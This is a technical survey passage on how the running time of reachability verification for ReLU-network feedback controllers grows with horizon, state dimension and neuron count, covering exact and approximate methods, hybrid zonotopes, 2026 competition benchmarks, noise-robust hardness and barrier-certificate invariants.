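A recurrent controller keeps an internal vector h from one step to the next, for example to estimate a speed that no sensor measures. Adding h to the state turns the system into an ordinary feedback loop. If the update of h uses only ReLUs and weighted sums, the closed-loop map is still piecewise affine, and reachability with k in unary stays in NP.

The memory increases the state dimension, but it usually starts at a fixed value. A plant with 4 variables and a memory of 64 numbers gives d = 68, while the initial region has only 4 dimensions. Methods that list linear regions need to divide up only those 4. The problem can still be hard over many steps, since the loop whose guessed certificate is encoded in the digits of one number also starts with a single free coordinate.

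Many recurrent networks use gates, which multiply a stored value by the output of a sigmoid to control how much of it is kept. A controller with gates combines products with smooth activations, so the NP result does not cover it even when the plant is affine.

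## How running time grows in verification tools

A verification tool's running time depends largely on how it stores the set of reachable states. If it keeps the set exact, either the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the horizon, or the description stays short but questions about it become slow to answer. If it replaces the set with a simpler, larger one after every step, each step is fast, but the result may be too loose to prove anything.

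### Following the exact set

An exact method pushes the initial region through the loop neuron by neuron. If a neuron is on in one part of a set and off in another, the method cuts the set along the boundary and follows the two parts separately. For the tent map, the interval [0.1, 0.11] needs no cut during the first five steps, which take it to [0.48, 0.8]. The sixth step cuts it at 1/2 and produces [0.96, 1] and [0.4, 1]. After seven steps there are three intervals, and after nine there are six.

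If the initial set is [0,1], a method that doesn't check for duplicates doubles the number of intervals at every step, even though each interval is a copy of [0,1]. With one state variable, a tool can merge overlapping intervals without adding unreachable states. In higher dimensions, the union of two polyhedra usually isn't a polyhedron, so replacing them with a single polyhedron that encloses both adds states that the loop can't reach. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that exact propagation with star sets, a common way to store polyhedra, can produce exponentially many sets in one pass through a network, and that every further step compounds the growth.

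### One integer program or many

A mixed-integer program adds at most s binary variables per step and leaves the search to a solver instead of listing the pieces. Akintunde and colleagues measured how the solving time grows with the horizon in their version of VerticalCAS, where the pilot has three possible accelerations at every step. They asked whether the two aircraft can be within 100 feet of each other vertically after exactly k seconds, for k from 1 to 6. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the other aircraft, which is descending toward it. They tested four initial descent rates separately, so only the relative altitude varies at the start of each test.

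They compared two encodings. One is a single program in which extra binary variables represent the pilot's choices. The other is a separate program for each of the 3^k sequences of choices, which they solved either one at a time or with eight processes in parallel. These are the times in seconds for the slowest descent, 19.5 feet per second, at which the aircraft is safe after each of the six horizons:

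| k | Separate programs (3^k) | Eight processes | One at a time | Average per program, one at a time | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.629 | 0.728 | 0.24 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.901 | 5.392 | 0.60 | 4.399 |
| 3 | 27 | 10.67 | 26.06 | 0.97 | 23.33 |
| 4 | 81 | 39.58 | 109.9 | 1.36 | over 7,200 |
| 5 | 243 | 145.6 | 433.5 | 1.78 | over 7,200 |
| 6 | 729 | 797.4 | 2,174 | 2.98 | over 7,200 |

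With eight processes, the time grew almost 1,270-fold from one step to six. The number of programs grew 243-fold over the same range, so most of the increase comes from the pilot's choices. The average time per program (the total divided by 3^k) grew only about twelvefold. It rose by about 0.4 seconds per step up to k = 5, then by 1.2 seconds at k = 6. Six horizons are too few to tell whether that last jump marks the start of steeper growth.

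The number of variables is a poor guide to solving time. The single program has 2,996 variables at one step and only 17,951 at six. Between three steps and four, it grew from 8,978 variables to 11,969, but the solving time rose from 23 seconds to more than the two-hour limit. The separate programs have up to 17,933 variables each, yet the solver needed only about three seconds per program.

A likely explanation is that fixing the pilot's accelerations in advance narrows the range of possible states at every later step, so the solver can settle more neurons as active or inactive before it starts to branch. In the single program, the bounds at each step must cover all three accelerations.

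Violations took much less time to find than to rule out. At the fastest descent, 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft can be in the danger zone from second 2 to second 5. With eight processes, the tool found a violation at k = 5 in 3.8 seconds but took 569 seconds to prove that the aircraft is out of danger at k = 6. That proof requires showing that all 729 programs are infeasible. Beyond three steps, the single program finished in only three cases, all of which contain a violation.

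Later work makes the exact program smaller before solving it. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, first compute rough bounds for every step, so that only undecided neurons keep a binary variable. They illustrate this with a small recurrent network whose memory z starts at 0 and changes at every step to

ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z), where y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

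The inputs x₁ and x₂ can each take any value between 0 and 1 at every step. Bounding each neuron separately gives y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 per step, although z actually stays at 0 because y₂ is always at least as large as y₁. These bounds are too loose to prove z ≤ 2 after three steps. But they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the neuron y₂ needs no binary variable, and the smaller exact program then proves that z stays at 0.

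On their benchmarks, Hosseini and colleagues were faster than earlier exact methods in every instance, by up to a factor of ten.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes store the exact reachable set without listing its pieces. An ordinary zonotope is the set of all points c + a₁g₁ + … + a_n g_n, where c is the center, the vectors gᵢ are called generators, and each coefficient aᵢ ranges over [−1, 1]. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose coefficients must be −1 or 1, and linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. For example, the points 2b + a, with b equal to −1 or 1 and a between −1 and 1, form the two intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. A hybrid zonotope with k binary generators can represent a union of up to 2^k polyhedra.

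An early method for feedback loops, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), has to simplify its sets along the way because the number of generators grows exponentially. With the construction in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), the number grows only linearly. Each step adds 4s continuous generators, s binary generators and 3s + d equations to the description of the initial region, where s is the number of neurons and d is the number of state variables. For an affine plant with six state variables and a network of 100 neurons, 50 steps add 20,000 continuous generators, 5,000 binary generators and 15,300 equations.

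A tool can also work backward from the forbidden region and compute which states lead into it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) gives a description of this set that also grows linearly with the number of steps. It uses six continuous generators, one binary generator and five equations per neuron per step, plus a fixed number for the state region.

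A short description of the set doesn't make reachability easy to decide. To find out whether the set meets the target, a tool must decide whether any choice of coefficients satisfies all the equations and gives a point in the target. This emptiness test is again a mixed-integer program with up to ks binary variables. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP, because the description can be built in polynomial time.

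*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the number of binary generators in two ways. The method assigns a binary generator only to undecided neurons, and it can replace the exact graph of some of these neurons with a larger set that needs no binary generator. To choose which neurons to relax in this way, it computes interval bounds for the whole horizon and ranks the undecided neurons of all layers and steps by a score. Relaxing more neurons makes the emptiness test easier but adds more unreachable states to the computed reachable set.

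### Enclosing the set after every step

Most tools for feedback loops approximate the set of reachable states at every step. Hu and colleagues' method encloses the next set of states in a polytope or an ellipsoid by solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has roughly one row for each state variable and each neuron. Its size doesn't depend on the number of earlier steps, so the total running time grows only linearly with the horizon.

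Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the semidefinite program with linear ones. Their method bounds the controller from above and below by affine functions of the state, and then finds the largest and smallest possible value of each state variable after the step. That takes two linear programs per variable. They compared the two methods on a double integrator, a plant whose state is a position and a velocity and whose control input is an acceleration. The controller had ten neurons and the test ran for five steps. They also split the initial region into 16 cells and followed each cell separately:

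| Method | Cells | Time (seconds) | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 1 | 0.63 | 848 |
| Linear programs | 16 | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Semidefinite programs | 1 | 20.31 | 206 |
| Semidefinite programs | 16 | 347.14 | 19.35 |

The excess area is the area of the computed set divided by that of the smallest box around a sample of simulated states, minus 1. Splitting into 16 cells made both methods about 16 times slower, but it also reduced the excess area of the linear programs by a factor of 43. The split linear programs were almost as tight as the split semidefinite programs and took a thirty-fifth of the time. Only the unsplit linear programs were too loose to prove that the loop avoids a forbidden region and ends in its goal.

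For every method, the excess grew with the number of steps, because each step also carries forward the unreachable states in the previous enclosure.

This growth can bring back the exponential running time that the method avoided. Suppose the enclosure becomes L times as wide at every step and may be at most ε wide after k steps. The initial cells must then be about ε/L^k wide, and covering a region of width 1 in d dimensions takes about (L^k/ε)^d of them. With L = 2 and two state variables, every additional step quadruples the number of cells. If the controller pulls trajectories together strongly enough that the enclosures don't widen, L is at most 1 and about (1/ε)^d cells are enough for any horizon.

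### What splitting costs

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, show how large such a partition can get on a realistic problem. They studied ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones that chooses one of five turn advisories every second. An intruder can enter the drone's sensor range at any point on a circle of radius 8,000 feet, with any inward heading. Both speeds are fixed, so the initial region has only two dimensions. They divided the circle into 629 arcs and the headings on each arc into 316 intervals, for a total of 198,764 cells.

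Even a small cell can split into many boxes during the run. If the bounds don't determine which advisory the network will give, the tool has to follow each possible one, so a single cell can become 5^20 boxes, or about 10^14, in 20 steps. Clavière and colleagues limit each cell to five boxes. Above that limit, the tool repeatedly merges the two closest boxes with the same advisory into one larger box. Running time then grows only linearly with the number of steps, but the larger boxes can cause a proof to fail.

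When a proof failed, the tool split the cell into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to two times. In the worst case, this would have produced 12.7 million cells. The analysis took about 12 days on a 24-core server and proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states. For the remaining states, it neither proved safety nor found a collision.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition described by Sasaki and colleagues gives a more recent picture. In 2026, four tools ran on the same hardware, and all of them enclose the reachable set instead of computing it exactly. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach attempted most of the benchmarks, with these times in seconds for the instances they verified:

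| Benchmark | d | Neurons per step | k | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | failed |
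| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | failed | no result | failed |

The fourth tool, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which can change the answer. It found a violation on a pendulum benchmark that the other three tools verified.

None of the three measures of size explains these times. The unicycle benchmark has the same horizon as the cruise control benchmark and five times as many neurons per step, but CORA took only two and a half times as long on it. The two navigation controllers have identical dimensions, but CORA's times for them differ by a factor of 180.

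The quadrotor benchmark seems to be slow to verify more because its initial region is wide than because it has many state variables. It has twice as many state variables as the attitude control benchmark, and its controller has the same hidden layers. But both benchmarks start with exactly six variables that can vary, since the quadrotor's other six start at 0. Each of the quadrotor's six ranges over an interval of width 0.8, compared with 0.01 for attitude control. When the developers of JuliaReach narrowed the quadrotor's intervals to 0.008, their tool verified it in 10 seconds, not much longer than the 7 seconds it took for attitude control. The plants and tool settings also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

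CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor from the full region by splitting it into 1,024 cells. It cut three of the six variables into eight parts each, one into two, and the others not at all. Cutting all six into eight parts each would have given 262,144 cells, which would have taken about ten days at the same rate.

In the benchmark with the longest horizon, a cart balances a pole, and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. No tool verified this benchmark from the full initial region, but CORA succeeded in 227 seconds after its developers shrank the range of every variable to 40% of its original size. The organizers suggest that frequent control steps make the enclosures looser. For spacecraft docking, they attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition, although CORA's enclosure also grew uncontrollably over the 40 steps.

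The competition also includes VerticalCAS over ten steps, but the tools assume that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the most dangerous one. Allowing all three accelerations at each step would give 59,049 sequences. With the simplification, no tool needed more than 0.4 seconds for any instance. However, assuming the middle acceleration can miss a violation. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the aircraft safe with the middle acceleration and found a violation with the most dangerous one.

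Small differences in running time between tools are weak evidence about their algorithms. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time for one double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and its time for an oscillating cart fell from 232 seconds to 66, after its developers reworked the software libraries it uses. The set of instances that the four tools could solve hardly changed.

### Changing one quantity at a time

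To attribute a running time to k, d or s, an experiment has to vary one of them and hold the other two fixed. Everett and colleagues came close to doing this for the neuron count by training controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each for the same double integrator. The time for their linear programs rose from 0.6 to 0.74 seconds, while the semidefinite method took more than 800 seconds for ten layers.

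They describe the growth in the semidefinite method's running time as apparently exponential, but polynomial growth could produce a similar curve. The program has an unknown for every pair of neurons, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the solving time is a polynomial of fairly high degree in the number of unknowns. Data from ten network sizes, none with more than 50 neurons, isn't enough to distinguish exponential from polynomial growth.

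Ferlez and Shoukry varied the size of lattice networks while keeping two state variables and three steps. They tested ten networks at each of four sizes, N = 8, 16, 24 and 32 affine functions, and gave each network its own random plant and initial region. They compared their tool, L-TLLBox, with the general-purpose verifier NNV in its approximate mode. L-TLLBox finished all 40 problems. NNV finished all ten with N = 8 and one with N = 16, and reached the four-day limit on the other 29. On the 11 problems that both finished, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times faster, and its final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's. On the N = 16 problem that NNV finished, NNV took 139,000 seconds, more than a day and a half, and L-TLLBox took 25 seconds.

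These numbers are several years old and don't describe current tools. The test also favored L-TLLBox, because every controller had the lattice structure it exploits, while NNV ran on the same networks after they were converted to a fully connected format. The test still shows how quickly a general method can run out of time as the network grows, even with only two state variables and three steps.

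No comparable experiment seems to exist for the state dimension. Adding a state variable usually means choosing a different plant and training a new controller, which also changes the neurons' behavior. Combining independent copies of one loop into a single system would avoid retraining, but each copy would add neurons, so s would grow along with d.

The horizon is much easier to vary, since only the number of steps changes. Even so, the VerticalCAS experiment stops at six steps, and the competition reports one total time per benchmark at a fixed horizon. Running the cruise control benchmark for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps from the same initial region, with the same tool settings, would measure the effect of the horizon directly.

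## What makes one instance harder than another of the same size

The two robot navigation controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition have the same state dimension, neuron count and horizon, yet CORA needed 180 times as long for one as for the other. The time to verify a single pass through a network also varies among instances of the same size. All networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark have five inputs and 300 neurons. Ladner and colleagues list the times for each instance. On the first 27, all safe, the tool nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds while PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.1 seconds, so difficulty depends on the method as well as the instance.

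### Undecided neurons

Most exact verifiers branch only on undecided neurons, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains. If there are U of them, the search has at most 2^U cases, however many other neurons the network contains. By the estimate in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), tighter bounds that settle ten more neurons divide the worst-case number of subproblems by 2^10, or 1,024.

In a feedback loop, U depends on how well the bounds hold up over the steps. Take the tent map again, with its neurons p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1/2), and start it in [0.1, 0.11]. A simple tool bounds p and q separately and then combines the bounds to get a range for the next state, 2p − 4q:

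| State | Exact range | Undecided | Range from separate bounds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ to x₂ | rises to [0.4, 0.44] | none | the same | none |
| x₃ | [0.8, 0.88] | none | [0.8, 0.88] | none |
| x₄ | [0.24, 0.4] | none | [0.08, 0.56] | q |
| x₅ | [0.48, 0.8] | q | [−0.08, 1.12] | p and q |
| x₆ | [0.4, 1] | q | [−2.48, 2.24] | p and q |

The ranges first differ at x₄. At x₃, p lies between 0.8 and 0.88 and q between 0.3 and 0.38. The tool computes its lower bound for x₄ from the smallest p and the largest q, 2 · 0.8 − 4 · 0.38 = 0.08, although no single state produces both values. The resulting range contains 1/2, so q becomes undecided. One step later the range extends below 0, and p becomes undecided too.

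Seven steps use 14 neurons, which would allow 16,384 activation patterns if none were decided. The separate bounds leave five neurons undecided, which allows at most 32 patterns. The exact ranges leave two undecided and allow four patterns, three of which occur.

A tool can avoid the loss at x₃ by treating each neuron as an affine function of the state. Since both neurons are on, the next state is 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x, which gives the exact range. This works until the first undecided neuron, which no single affine function describes. The solver can then branch, and fixing one neuron can also decide neurons at later steps. If the solver fixes q as off at x₅, then x₅ lies in [0.48, 0.5] and x₆ in [0.96, 1], so q must be on at x₆ and needs no branching there.

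Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that separate bounds typically grow exponentially with the number of layers. An unrolled loop has at least one layer per step, so these bounds tend to be loosest for long horizons. Tighter bounds take time to compute. One method they describe solves two optimization problems per neuron to find the smallest and largest input the neuron can receive. An unrolled loop with 5,000 neurons would require solving 10,000 such problems before the search begins.

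A direct way to test the importance of undecided neurons is to add some without changing what the network computes. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, present a tool called ReluSplitter that does this. A simple identity shows why it is possible. Suppose the input z of a neuron always lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron is on and outputs z. Since

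z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

two undecided neurons can replace it. The correct answer stays the same, but Li and Nguyen found that verification can become much harder. The replacement in this example also adds a neuron, but a neuron that the bounds settle would have needed no branching.

The 2026 competition for network verifiers included 120 instances from ReluSplitter, some original and some rewritten. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds but never branches, proved only 28 of the 96 safe instances. On a malware classification benchmark, it proved 120 of 121 safe instances. The two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both branch, and they solved all 120 ReluSplitter instances within the time limits.

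### The initial region and contraction

Dividing the tent map's output weights by 4 gives a loop of exactly the same size,

G(x) = ReLU(x)/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2).

G computes x/2 for x ≤ 1/2 and (1 − x)/2 for x > 1/2. The first step maps [0, 1] into [0, 1/4], and every later step halves the state. Only q at the first step can be either active or inactive, so G has two activation patterns at every horizon, whereas the tent map has 1,048,576 after twenty steps.

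The halving also tightens loose bounds. Bounding the two neurons of G separately gives the range [−1/2, 1/2] after one step, which leaves p undecided. The next range is [0, 1/4], and all later neurons are decided. Over twenty steps, bounding the neurons separately leaves 2 of the 40 undecided for G and 39 of the 40 for the tent map.

More generally, suppose that each step of F multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L < 1. All trajectories then approach a single fixed point, and those that start within a distance D of it are within L^t · D after t steps. If every point where a neuron switches is at least γ away from the fixed point, no neuron can switch again once L^t · D is below γ, and a longer horizon adds no patterns. (For G the fixed point is 0, where p switches, but no state falls below 0.) With D = 1, γ = 0.01 and L = 0.9, this takes 44 steps, which is longer than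 most benchmark horizons, so slow contraction doesn't necessarily make a short horizon easy.

In an expanding loop, a smaller initial region delays the growth in the number of linear pieces to check. Each piece of the tent map's k-step graph has width 1/2^k, so an interval of width w meets at most w · 2^k + 2 pieces. Halving w therefore allows one more step with the same bound. For w = 0.01 and twenty steps, the bound is about 10,500 pieces, compared with about a million for the whole unit interval.

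A loop can also contract while a tool's enclosures expand. Suppose each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.8. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square, so each box is about 1.13 times as wide as the last. After 50 steps, the box is about 480 times its original width, while the true region is about 1/70,000 of its original width.

Training can matter more than the size of the region. Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN reached a limit of 1,000 seconds on image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each network. The task was to prove that no small change to the pixels alters the answer. The networks below classify the CIFAR-10 image collection:

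| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 658 |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 1,433 |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 134 |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 132 |

The larger input regions led to fewer timeouts, partly because the networks in the last two rows misclassify many unchanged images, which are immediate violations. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rate for the standard network was still about 7.9% at the smaller radius and 2.3% at the larger. This is probably because the developers trained each network to be provably robust at its own radius, and robustness to larger changes requires a function that varies less, which considerably reduces accuracy. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in one case and made no difference in the other, so the neuron count alone doesn't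 explain them either.

### How many linear regions trained networks have

A network with U undecided neurons has at most 2^U patterns, but the geometry of the input space often permits far fewer. For two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the worst-case bound behind region enumeration is about 25 million regions. Typical networks fall well below this bound. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that a randomly initialized network has, on average and up to constants, at most as many patterns as its total number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, which here is 200², or 40,000. In the paper's experiments, the counts stayed at this order of magnitude during training, even on tasks that required memorization.

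This estimate depends on depth only through the total number of neurons, so if it held for unrolled loops, the number of patterns would grow like k^d instead of exponentially in k. The tent map shows that it doesn't always hold, and the case of one input shows why. A neuron switches where its input crosses zero. A curve whose rises and falls add up to V crosses a level placed at random in a range of length R at most V/R times on average. If slopes stay moderate from layer to layer, so does V, and each neuron adds only a few regions. The slopes of the tent map double at every step, so V is 2^k after k steps. A loop also uses the same thresholds at every step, so the curve that crosses a threshold already depends on that threshold, and an average over independent weights doesn't carry over directly.

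Measured region counts for unrolled control loops are hard to find, partly because exact counting is slow. Plate and colleagues count regions by starting in one, computing which neurons form its borders, and crossing each border by switching the corresponding neuron. This method visits every region once, so its running time grows with the number of regions.

The count is still only a rough guide to verification time. A good bound can rule out thousands of regions at once, and weak bounds can make a solver examine activation patterns that no state produces.

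### Do hard instances need finely tuned weights?

Hardness proofs use carefully constructed weights, which raises the suspicion that hard instances would never arise by chance. Instances that come from these proofs are not necessarily hard to solve. One benchmark in the 2026 competition encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses as networks with up to 700 hidden neurons. Four tools solved all 100 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

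Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studied whether small random changes to the weights remove the difficulty. An adversary first chooses a network. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the result is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the output threshold do not change.

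The theorem shows that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network the adversary might choose, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This holds even for σ = 2^−11 (about 0.0005) and for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per neuron.

An ordinary reduction from 3-SAT would fail under this noise, because a single false clause changes the output by a constant amount while the total effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. The proof therefore starts from a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian's network has four neurons per clause. Each true clause adds 1/3 to the output, and rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers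 the output.

For 6,000 clauses, the largest output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 otherwise. With a threshold of 1,900, the noise must shift the output by at least 100 to change the answer. Its average total effect is about 54 by a worst-case estimate. The 100 and the 54 both grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, so the probability of a changed answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would then let us solve the original problem by building the network, adding noise, and running the verifier with a time limit.

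Soltanalian's simulations show why the gap has to grow. Soltanalian measured the noise level at which a guarantee that the answer is unchanged holds half the time. As the number of blocks of clauses rose from one to 128, this level stayed near 0.0011 when every block contributed to the gap, but fell to about 0.0000085 over the same range when only one did.

The theorem concerns networks that an adversary designed, so it doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard. The number of inputs also grows with the size of the formula. Soltanalian points out that fast algorithms remain possible when the input dimension is fixed, when few neurons are undecided, or when training produces wide margins.

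A single pass is also one step of a loop, so one-step reachability stays hard under this noise if the state dimension can grow. The theorem leaves open whether long-horizon reachability stays hard under noise when the state dimension is fixed. A loop reuses its weights, so the same errors recur at every step. In a base-4 stack, an error of 2^−11 grows to 2 after six removals, and the tape can no longer be read from the stack. A different starting state could compensate for some errors, but the digits that encode the formula are fixed in advance.

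The exponential growth in patterns, by contrast, doesn't require fine tuning. Suppose a noisy tent map still sends [0, 1] into itself and its slopes are steeper than 1.999 everywhere. The total rise and fall of its k-step graph is then more than 1.999^k. Each affine piece contributes at most 1 to this total, so the graph has more than 1.999^k pieces, or about 1.04 million for twenty steps. Interval propagation still decides reachability quickly for this map, so robust exponential growth in patterns doesn't imply robust hardness.

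### Replacing the horizon with an invariant

An invariant makes the check independent of the horizon. To verify that F maps a set S into itself, a tool checks whether any state in S can leave S in one step, which involves s neurons instead of ks. For the tent map and the interval [0, 1], checking two affine pieces covers every horizon, including those for which the unrolled graph has millions of pieces.

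A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function V. V must satisfy V(x) ≤ 0 on the initial region, V(x) > 0 on the target, and V(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever V(x) ≤ 0. If V is itself a ReLU network with v neurons, the last condition involves s + 2v neurons, because V appears twice. For a loop with s = 100 neurons and 50 steps, a certificate with v = 100 neurons would reduce the problem from 5,000 neurons to 300.

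However, the check must cover a much larger region. In the cruise control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 meters per second, but an invariant must include every speed that the cars may reach later. Wider ranges leave more neurons undecided, contain more linear regions, and take more cells to cover. The amount of computation no longer depends on k, but it can grow exponentially with d, and one-step verification remains exponential in the number of undecided neurons in the worst case.

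Someone also has to find the certificate, which may not exist. An invariant proves safety for all time, so a loop that is safe for k steps but unsafe later cannot have one. For example, from [0.1, 0.11], the tent map avoids [0.85, 0.9] for two steps and enters it at the third. Adding a step counter to the state lets S change over time, but the proof must then cover every step again.

In recent benchmarks, tools have checked some certificates quickly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a Lyapunov function, which decreases at every step until the system reaches its goal, so every set of states where the function is below a given level is an invariant. The system is a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, and a small ReLU network approximates its motion. Each of the 80 instances covers the states between two levels of the function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each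 solved all 80, proving 68 and finding violations in 12, under time limits that averaged about 27 seconds. NNV and PyRAT found nine and eight violations but completed no proofs. The proofs apply to the approximating network, so a guarantee for the quadrotor would also need a bound on the approximation error.

Another benchmark, cersyve, requires proofs over a whole bounded state space for control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks combine the controller, the plant and the certificate. The tool must verify that the certified states satisfy the safety constraint and that the loop never leaves those states.

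*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) checks the conditions for ReLU barrier certificates region by region. In its experiments, listing the regions took far longer than checking them, and the time increased with the number of regions. So even when an invariant eliminates the repeated steps, enumerating regions can still take most of the time.
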